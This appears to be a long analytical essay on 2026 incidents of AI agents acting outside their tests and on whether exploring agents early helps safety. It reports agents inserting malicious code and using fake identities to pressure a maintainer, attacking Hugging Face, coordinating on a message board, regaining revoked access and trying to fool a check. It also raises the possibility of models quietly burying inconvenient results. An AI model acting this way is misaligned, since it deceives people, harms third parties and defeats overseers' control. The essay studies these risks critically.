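Anthropic told the agents to attack and said the targets weren't real. An agent with good intentions could have done the same harm if it believed this, so we don't need any of the takeover accounts to explain the case. The closest of the mechanisms discussed earlier is a gap in a plain-language goal, because the instructions didn't cover the possibility that the supposedly simulated targets were real. This explanation depends on how convincing the supposed simulation was. An agent that saw clear signs of a real company's systems and carried on would have more in common with the agents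 that attacked Hugging Face.

### Fake identities in a government test

AISI staff discovered their case within days because they noticed unusual data leaving their systems. They were testing how well agents could solve two hacking challenges. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out whether people could misuse the models.

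AISI found 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), covers 122 attempts and dates the activity to 25–28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the 19 actions came from 10 of the runs, with 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone outside.

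*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes the worst of the actions. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and then created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

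The takeover accounts did predict agents that deceive people because it helps with a goal. But ARC Evals had to ask its agents to run a phishing campaign, whereas AISI's agents invented supporters for their code without being asked. These agents did the kind of thing that one of OpenAI's agents had vetoed earlier the same month, so that veto is weak evidence of what other agents will refuse to do.

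The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI lists five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. This is another gap in a goal stated in plain language, but it is a weak excuse, since few people would need to be told not to use false identities to insert malicious code into somebody else's software.

About 8% of AISI's runs and a tiny fraction of Anthropic's involved unauthorised action. The rates aren't comparable because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful breaches across a much broader set of tests.

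### Placing the cases on a scale

Whether these cases count as a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two influential definitions. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". All three cases arguably meet this definition, as does an agent that merely cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and none of the cases comes close to meeting it.

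Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. They judge an event by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

| Degree | What it means | Rough boundary | Cases from summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Economic damage below $1.4 billion | All three, on present evidence |
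| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | $1.4 billion or more | None |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | None |

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 American government assessment of national risks, which set $1 billion as the point at which a cyberattack on data becomes nationally important. Stix and colleagues adjusted that amount for inflation. They then searched 130 publications for accounts of AI escaping control and found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. The least expensive of the 12 would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so all 12 are larger than the cases of 2026 seem to be.

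They plot the scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100, where damage of *d* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). The top of the scale, $550 trillion, stands for human extinction, and the boundary of $1.4 billion scores 62. If the Hugging Face attack cost everyone involved a total of $100 million, a made-up figure that may well be too high, it would score 54. Because the scale is logarithmic, the damage would have to be 14 times greater to reach the boundary and 5.5 million times greater to reach the top, even though 54 is more than halfway up the scale.

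Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their method cannot identify an event that does little damage but is hard to stop. The Hugging Face case partly fits that description. Agents rebuilt their message board soon after OpenAI had erased it, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind to regain control. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut down nearly all work with the research model and related models within days. That supports calling the case a deviation, though one that was harder to stop than its cost alone would suggest.

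The scale also leaves out the gradual loss of control to competing companies and their agents described earlier, because Stix and colleagues considered such outcomes too uncertain to put a cost on. We therefore can't infer anything about that danger from a low score for the 2026 cases.

### From small incidents to large ones

In a takeover, AI systems would have to keep their power when people tried to take it back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from able to do this. They ran on OpenAI's computers, in runs that OpenAI had started and could end. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of those still running noticed they had lost access and decided to wait for it to return. The agents also never achieved their own goal in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, and they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

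The cases bear on one step in Carlsmith's estimate of takeover risk, the 65% chance that some systems will meet inputs that cause them to seek power. An impossible task was such an input, at least on a small scale. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing resources. But even treating this step as certain would raise the risk given that AGI has arrived, the product of his last four steps, only from about 10% to about 15%. Another of those steps is that the power-seeking grows until people permanently lose control, which he put at 40%. The evidence on that step is mixed. Hugging Face stopped the agents within days, but OpenAI, which was running the test, didn't notice them for almost two weeks.

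Some lessons should carry over to more capable agents. Agents can now find and exploit weaknesses that their developers did not know about, without continuous human direction. Hundreds of them can join a project they know is out of bounds without any of them telling a human. More capable agents would presumably be better at both, and less likely to waste effort on a check that doesn't exist. But three accidents in unusual tests are far too few to show how often small incidents grow into disasters, and a cause that produces small incidents may not produce large ones.

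### How far the test conditions explain the behaviour

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It has some evidence that its ordinary products are safer. In preliminary experiments, using the scaffold and standing instructions of its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. The company also says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. This evidence fits Herd's view that an agent's behaviour depends on how people assemble it as well as on the model.

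A hundredfold reduction for each agent might not make group attacks a hundred times rarer, though. One agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. Agents with better instructions would also be slower to join, so the effect on groups could be larger or smaller than the effect on single agents, and OpenAI's experiments don't show which.

Safeguards are relaxed in more than a few unusual tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its research often runs without the protections in its products, and the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. Developers first run their newest and most capable models under these conditions. Three organisations also had accidents of this general kind in close succession, which makes it harder to regard any one of them as an isolated event.

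Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that were at fault. Each chose what to look for and what to publish, which plausibly biased the evidence. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, but this is hard to believe of the largest case, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved.

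The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the main check on this, but it had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say they disclosed any important removals. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The three of them also had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search it. They caught Sol making mistakes. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule this out.

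They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They say this affected some of their drafting decisions but that they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed questions did not include whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances, which matters most for any comparison with takeover. METR had argued that an inquiry into such an incident should ask this, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's agents held back from some actions, such as deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. No one has established whether they would still have held back if those actions had been the only way to pass.

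## The argument for exploring agents sooner

Christiano argued in 2023 that waiting to explore agents has downsides, although the incidents of summer 2026 happened while people were testing agents and seem like a reason to test them less, or later. Much of his argument is only about the timing of progress, and it would apply even if agents were no safer than other AI systems. The rest is about what people learn from studying agents closely.

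### Easy gains and who takes them

In 2023, AI companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano reasoned that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal to what AI could do, a little extra money could buy a large improvement. He called this "dry tinder". Researchers call it an overhang, meaning capability that people could reach quickly with little further effort because they have put in so little so far.

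Suppose a language model could do most of an accountant's work if it had a good memory and a routine for checking its arithmetic, but nobody has built them. It looks like a mediocre assistant, so governments and safety researchers prepare for mediocre assistants. Then a company decides the model could be profitable, a few dozen engineers build the missing parts in six months, and everyone else has six months to adjust. If hobbyists and academics had built those parts two years earlier, automated accountants would have arrived sooner, but the company's engineers would have had little left to improve.

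Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. This fraction is called the clawback, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. Later progress would slow partly because general work on agents would already be done, and partly because companies would already have done the specialised work of making a product useful in one trade.

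The clawback can't be positive for every input to AI progress. If every input arrived a day earlier, all later progress would also come a day earlier, so the average clawback across all inputs is zero. Christiano expected it to be positive for neglected areas and negative for areas that already had plenty of money. He thought it was probably positive for all software and well below zero for making more and better chips.

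A negative clawback means that a day gained now leads to further gains later. Some people thought AI investment in general worked this way, because success attracts money, which brings more success. Christiano believed that both theory and the previous ten years of AI were evidence of the opposite, though he admitted that the question wasn't entirely simple.

### Why a later day might be worth two

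Losing a day now to gain half a day later makes sense only if the later time is more useful, and Christiano thought it would be. He expected many more people to work on the risk once AI systems became risky, and they would be able to produce failures in the laboratory and study systems much like the ones they feared. He guessed that an extra day with very powerful systems would be about twice as useful as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more useful.

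He saw the same pattern in policy, because governments react mostly to what AI can already do. In his view, an extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years before, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. He considered the objection that valuable policy research comes mainly from altruists, who wouldn't work more on AI just because it had become more capable. He found this implausible, because there was more such research than before, and it was better and more relevant.

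AI systems may also eventually do much of the research, which seems to make later days even more valuable. Christiano left this out because the same systems would speed up AI progress, so work done now would recover less time later. He thought the two effects cancelled out.

As an illustration, he thought people would have been safer if humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on a larger number of worse computers. Any further step would have been extremely expensive and therefore easier to regulate, and the world's computers could have run fewer copies of the model. He didn't extend this conclusion to 2023, when society was investing much more in understanding AI and adapting to it. He expected further acceleration from then on to do harm on balance, but saw agents as an unusually favourable case.

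### The timing argument as a formula

If an ordinary day in 2023 is worth 1, the value of speeding up AI by one day through better agents is:

net value = clawback × worth of a later day − worth of a day now

Christiano's central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 in this formula, which is not his own. That is why he called the sign of the effect ambiguous.

For example, suppose people have 1,000 days to prepare before AI becomes very powerful and another 500 days afterwards. If each later day is twice as useful for preparing, the total is equivalent to 1,000 + 2 × 500 = 2,000 early days. Speeding up agents by one day leaves 999 early days and 500.5 later ones, which is equivalent to 999 + 2 × 500.5 = 2,000 early days. People have half a day less in total but can prepare just as well.

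Other guesses give very different results:

| Clawback | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth 2, the result ranges from a clear loss to a clear gain across the clawbacks Christiano considered plausible. It falls to −2 if momentum makes the clawback negative, say −0.5. If later days are worth no more than present ones, speeding up loses value at every clawback in his range. Christiano also wrote that a day now for half a day later would probably be a good trade. That is true only if a later day is worth more than 2, so he evidently leaned towards the right-hand side of the table.

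The returned time must also come when it is useful. If companies would have invested in agents within a year anyway, progress slows in a year, when systems are only slightly more powerful. A day then might be worth 1.2 days now, so the net value is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.4.

We also can't use Christiano's 2023 figures to decide whether to speed up agents now, because they are out of date. By 2026 companies were training their leading models to work as agents, so agents were no longer neglected, and the present had become part of the more valuable time that he hoped to gain.

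### What people gain from knowing

The formula leaves out what people learn. Christiano told a commenter that the part of his essay about this learning was probably more important than the part about agents and timing, and that either part alone was enough to justify sharing information about what agents can do.

Companies that underestimate their models are likely to take too few precautions. For example, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on what a thief could do with it. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes that its model cannot tell a test from real use or get around the company's controls. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it assumed that the agents in its hacking test were isolated from one another.

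Christiano also expected information about AI's abilities to be a main influence on policy, unless a dramatic event such as an AI system taking over a data centre had already alarmed governments. Clear evidence would make reckless policies harder to defend. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He weighed this against two possible harms. People who learn that AI is better than they thought may invest more in it, and researchers who learn exactly where it fails may improve it faster. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about AI's capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration. For example, if sharing cut the risk by 20%, the acceleration would add back 2% to 4%.

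He had several reasons for thinking the downsides were small. People who build language models already know them well, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The companies pushing hardest were already short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would speed them up less than proportionately. People also tend to discover useful tricks whether or not anyone publicises them. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people had independently found that it did better when it reasoned in writing.

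Even if Christiano overestimated the ratio by a factor of almost five, sharing would still do more good than harm. But he didn't derive the ratio or the "tens of percent" from data, and he compared the benefits only with the harm from faster progress, leaving out accidents during the tests.

### Adding the footnote

The footnote implies that a day now is worth less, because alignment researchers may spend part of it on the wrong danger. Suppose that alignment research provides 60% of the value of a present day, that policy and other preparations provide the rest, and that half of the research is misdirected. The day then loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of its value, leaving 0.7. With Christiano's central guesses for the other terms, the net value becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.7 = +0.3, so speeding up agents now looks worthwhile. The 60% and the half are illustrative, and Christiano gave no figures for either.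 The example doesn't show whether alignment research in 2023 was in fact misdirected.

The footnote's argument matters mainly when the other considerations are closely balanced. If the clawback is 0.25, the same assumptions give a net loss of 0.2 (0.25 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.2). If alignment research provides only 20% of a day's worth and half of it is misdirected, the gain at a clawback of 0.5 shrinks to 0.1.

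The calculation also assumes that a later day is still worth the full 2. That is reasonable only if researchers have discovered the real danger by then and turned their attention to it. If they are still working on the wrong problem, the later day also loses 30% of its worth and falls to 1.4. The net value is then 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.7 = 0, and the gain from the footnote disappears. That gain therefore depends heavily on whether exploring agents would reveal the danger.

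Exploring can do harm as well, so the formula needs another term:

net value = clawback × worth of a later day − worth of a day now − harm done by exploring

The harm is measured in ordinary days of preparation lost for each day of acceleration. With the illustrative numbers, the net value is 0.3 minus the harm, so the timing argument fails once the harm exceeds 0.3. Beyond that point, only the value of what people learn could justify exploring agents.

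That limit is strict. Suppose a programme of work on agents speeds up AI by 30 days. The gain is 30 × 0.3, or 9 ordinary days of preparation. If we count a catastrophe as the loss of a century of preparation, or 36,500 days, the chance that the programme causes one must be less than 9 in 36,500, or about 1 in 4,000. A century is an arbitrary figure and probably too low for human extinction, and a higher figure would make the limit stricter.

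### Looking for a danger nobody has described

If agents pose a danger that nobody has described, people can learn more from studying them than from studying something familiar. But studying them is also more dangerous, because testers guard against the failures they expect. OpenAI, for example, had not expected its agents to build a message board.

The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that the unknown danger exists. If it does, let *q* be the chance that exploring reveals it harmlessly and *r* the chance that exploring sets it off. If *B* is the benefit of finding out in time and *D* is the damage from an accident, the expected value of exploring is:

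*p* × (*q* × *B* − *r* × *D*)

Greater worry about an unknown danger raises *p*, but *p* multiplies the benefit and the harm equally, so raising it can't make exploring worthwhile if it wasn't already. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 0.5, *B* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the bracket comes to 5 − 1 = +4 and exploring is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 100, the bracket comes to 5 − 10 = −5, and exploring becomes more harmful as *p* rises.

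So the suspicion in Christiano's footnote isn't by itself a reason to explore agents. A better argument for his word "sooner" is that weak agents can do little damage. An accident with the agents that ARC Evals tested in 2023, for example, would probably have been minor.

However, weak agents may not show the danger. Nobody could have learned much from the agents of 2023 about how 1,200 far more capable ones would organise themselves. The best time to explore is when agents are capable enough to fail in new ways but cannot yet do lasting harm. Such a period exists only if the danger appears in a mild form first, and people may not recognise the period while it lasts.

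Exploration could also give false reassurance if AI systems help carry it out. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a model could quietly alter results or bury inconvenient ones. People might then conclude they had looked for a danger and found none.

A test can harm people who never agreed to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the attack on Hugging Face was like an aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. The company running a test gets most of the knowledge and any profit, while other people bear part of the damage, so the company has a reason to accept more risk than they would.

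### Which kinds of exploring the argument supports

Measuring agents under supervision has the strongest support. It provides the knowledge that Christiano wanted and speeds up progress relatively little, and testers can start with weak agents and tight restrictions. A commenter on his essay usefully suggested asking what other people would build anyway. Testing something like ChaosGPT in a controlled setting shortly before somebody releases it is clearly helpful, because the release will happen regardless. Building a better ChaosGPT that nobody else would have tried is much harder to defend, though testers often can't tell which of the two they are doing.

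The case for publishing results depends on Christiano's guess that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the downsides. Another commenter worried that companies would compete for the highest scores on ARC Evals' tasks to show that they had the most capable model. ARC Evals had partly avoided this by reporting how many agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare models.

Improving scaffolds has much weaker support. Its value depends heavily on the timing formula, which gives no gain under Christiano's central guesses and a modest gain only if the footnote is right and accidents are rare. Christiano also liked scaffolds because they make an agent's work readable, but training agents on whole tasks has weakened that reason.

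His argument does not support releasing agents to the public. Public release exposes many more people to accidents, and testers can learn a lot without it.

Christiano also saw exploring agents as compatible with slowing down. If the language models of 2023 could have transformed the world with the right scaffold, he thought the most important thing would have been to notice this and slow progress beyond GPT-4. People could then have used relatively safe models for important work without building more dangerous ones. On this view, someone might explore agents early to find out whether it is time to stop training larger models.

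### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023 a few months before Christiano's essay, makes the argument for release that Christiano didn't. It says the company should release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people use them, rather than keep AI in the laboratory until it is extremely powerful and then hope to get its release right at the first attempt.

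A gradual transition lets people discover what AI does well and badly while the stakes are fairly low, and it gives governments time to write rules. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without experience was very difficult. It also said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

OpenAI thanked Christiano, among others, at the end of the document, so the two arguments may not be independent. Both assume that people prepare better when they have access to real systems. But Christiano mainly wanted people to measure agents and share the results, whereas OpenAI wanted the public to use its products, which also earn it money. OpenAI acknowledged that releasing its systems might at some point do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious people or speeding up a race, and said it would change its plans significantly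 in that case.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states the assumption behind this strategy more clearly. OpenAI used to imagine the arrival of AGI as a sudden jump. If that were right, people would learn little about strong systems from experience with weak ones, and the best preparation would be to practise extreme caution. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld the language model GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of gradually improving systems, and thinks releasing them helps safety because people learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

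Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected that this way of thinking favours release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that happening.

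OpenAI assumes a high *q*, because it expects dangers to become apparent in time, and MIRI assumes an enormous *D*. Both could be right, since people could learn a great deal from gradual release about fraud, addiction or bad medical advice and still be unprepared for a danger that appears only above some level of AI ability.

OpenAI's argument also depends on being able to reverse a mistake. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. OpenAI partly recognised this when it said that anyone planning to share a model's weights should consider how malicious people might modify it. It also listed alternatives to open release for riskier systems, such as giving only trusted users access or releasing tools that an AI developed instead of the AI itself.

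### What OpenAI says now

By 2026 OpenAI was using the idea of gradual release to defend something much closer to supervised testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model built to work for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved its safeguards and restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so people need to watch models in real use and be able to stop them.

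This is good evidence that exploration can reveal failures nobody had thought to test for. But it also shows that a model kept inside a company can still have effects outside it, since this one had got around restrictions on its access to the outside world.

A month later, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. The company had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. The new monitoring also made research more expensive, adding about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, had already recognised part of the problem in April 2025 by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest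 risk level, "Critical", whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI still sees a need to press ahead. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), written in June by its chief executive and chief scientist, said that researchers would need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. This goes further than Christiano's argument, because it treats more capable AI as a tool for safety research as well as its subject. But Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow development when safety work fell behind.

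In November 2026 OpenAI was releasing some systems in stages. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company first gave this model, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. It planned to give access to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have begun to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Embedded assessment is much closer to what Christiano recommended than a public release is, provided the assessors can publish what they find.

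Competition still affects how long OpenAI is willing to wait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after holding back GPT-6.1, and days before its rival Anthropic's planned initial public offering. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, with their internet access cut off. Cutting off access should make accidents during training less likely, but it may also leave OpenAI knowing less about how the models will behave once customers connect them to the internet.

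## The argument for buying time first

Christiano argues for exploring agents sooner even though any clawback below 1 leaves people with fewer days in total. His argument depends on the later days being more useful, which is plausible for experiments on AI systems but less plausible for work that takes a long time regardless of what the systems can do.

Suppose again that people have 1,000 days before AI becomes very powerful and 500 afterwards. Speeding up agents by 30 days leaves 970 days before and 515 after, or 1,485 in all. On Christiano's central guesses this loses nothing, because each later day counts double. But if governments need 1,490 days to negotiate a treaty, train inspectors and secure data centres, they now finish five days late instead of ten days early. Governments may work harder once AI frightens them, as Christiano expected, but extra effort can't shorten every step.

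The clawback may also be lower than he guessed. A commenter on his essay objected that people who work on agents get better at building them, so when stronger language models arrive, these people will already know how to turn them into capable agents. Nvidia's training run is a small example, since it relied on an existing scaffold, OpenHands. If early work speeds up later work more than using up the easy gains slows it, the clawback is negative, and people lose more than a day for each day of acceleration.

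### What others would have built anyway

Exploring an agent adds little danger when somebody else is about to build the same one anyway, as with ChaosGPT, but then there is also less reason to hurry. If agents are the obvious way to build powerful AI, companies will develop them without encouragement, as another reader pointed out, and safety researchers who explore them first gain only a short head start. If agents aren't the obvious way, early exploration changes what people build, and the explorers share responsibility for the result.

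The commenter who used ChaosGPT as an example also warned against every large AI company building its own version of something dangerous because it expects the others to. The commenter thought somebody would have made ChaosGPT whatever the companies did, and expected most cases to be similar. That expectation looks less likely to hold in 2026. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so its test didn't anticipate something the public was about to face. OpenAI could answer that a rival would soon have had a comparable model, but the commenter warned about companies acting on that expectation.

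### When a mistake is permanent

One reader noticed that Christiano's argument assumes the next big jump in ability almost certainly won't kill everyone, and thought the chance that it would was too large to ignore. If that chance is 10%, a later day worth 2 to the survivors is worth only 1.8 in advance, because people might not live to use it. Under Christiano's central guesses, each day of acceleration then loses a tenth of a day instead of breaking even. Days before the jump also become more valuable, because people can use them to prevent the disaster.

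Waiting has a further advantage when nobody knows what the danger is, because people can reverse a decision to wait but not a permanent disaster. With the invented numbers used earlier for an unknown danger, exploring was worth +4 if the chance of an accident was 1 in 1,000 and −5 if it was 1 in 100. Suppose the chance today is 1 in 100, and a year's work on isolating agents would cut it to 1 in 1,000. Exploring next year is then better than exploring now or never, provided the delay itself reduces the value by less than 4. But somebody has to do that work, or the risk will be the same a year later.

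In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base their case for caution on the precautionary principle. They argue that when a harm could be extremely severe and nobody can say how likely it is, people should evaluate the risk before taking it and avoid experiments that might end in catastrophe. They point to the principle's use in research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Both are good comparisons because the experiments could cause the harm they investigate.

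But the principle doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how capable an agent must be before testing it becomes the kind of risk that testing was meant to prevent. ARC Evals' 2023 agents were almost certainly below that level, but this is much less certain for the agents OpenAI tested in July 2026.

### Building something other than agents

Delay is easier to accept if people can have most of the benefits of AI in the meantime, and Bengio and colleagues think this is possible. They argue that a system's agency depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. They want to keep the intelligence and remove as much of the other two as possible.

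They call their proposed system Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. A chemist might ask how likely a new compound is to damage the liver and get an estimate with the reasons for it. A further network would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between rival theories, and people would carry them out.

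Several features of the design are meant to keep goals from developing. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed body of data and never from the effects of its own answers. It would start afresh with each question, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. People could also ask it to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which removes any advantage in making a self-fulfilling forecast.

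Theories with hidden aims would also start out less probable because the system would favour short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability, so a theory with 10 bits of added instructions would start out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable than the same theory without them. An elaborate secret plan would need far more than 10 bits. Bengio and colleagues still want more research on this threat.

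Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents that people build anyway. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability is too high. In the longer run, Bengio and colleagues want the system to help people find out whether they can build a safe superintelligent agent. They don't rule out building one eventually, since people might need it to defend against a rogue system.

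Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025, and the version Bengio and colleagues propose for the near future adapts existing language models. A guardrail built this way would have a weakness described earlier, because an agent's plan can contain instructions to the model that grades it. People could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, doing it and reporting the result. A scaffold can automate this loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and want security measures and laws to prevent it. Their design therefore offers much less protection against people who supply a bad goal than against bad goals that arise in training.

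*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would forbid much less. It ranks systems by how much control people hand over to them.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the program does |
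| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it can write and run new code | Nothing |

They object only to the last level, full autonomy. They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They found no clear benefit that would justify the risks of full autonomy. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

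Mitchell and colleagues drew on what researchers, companies and journalists had said about agents, so their analysis can identify plausible harms but not how common they are. They also found that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, so "no clear benefit" sounds too strong. The boundary of full autonomy is also hard to apply. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top level of the table, but elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". OpenAI's agents had such constraints in the hacking test and broke through them. A ban on fully autonomous agents would therefore depend on how well developers can contain less autonomous ones. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months later.

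### The calls of 2026

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Bengio signed it and that Mitchell opposed it because it neglected the harms AI was already causing. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign. Three years later, people inside those companies were asking for something similar.

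The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warned that this could make it harder for people to keep control. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was willing to pause, but only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued the same week that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should make the rules.

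In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The letter says society may need to buy time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". It asks the American government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for doing so. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment.

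The headline goes further than the letter, which asks for the ability to slow down later. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this distinction let people sign even if they disagreed about whether to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people "much-needed time". But according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how many employees want the ability to slow down than of how many would slow down now.

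Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was persuaded that September because AI progress had become much faster since the summer, with AI helping to build AI, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this forecast. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, $300 billion in damage scores 78, far above their threshold of 62 for a bounded loss of control.

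He is more specific than the letter about how to use the time. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with it. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that researchers can now learn an enormous amount from existing models, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants time for testing, for better day-to-day operations and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

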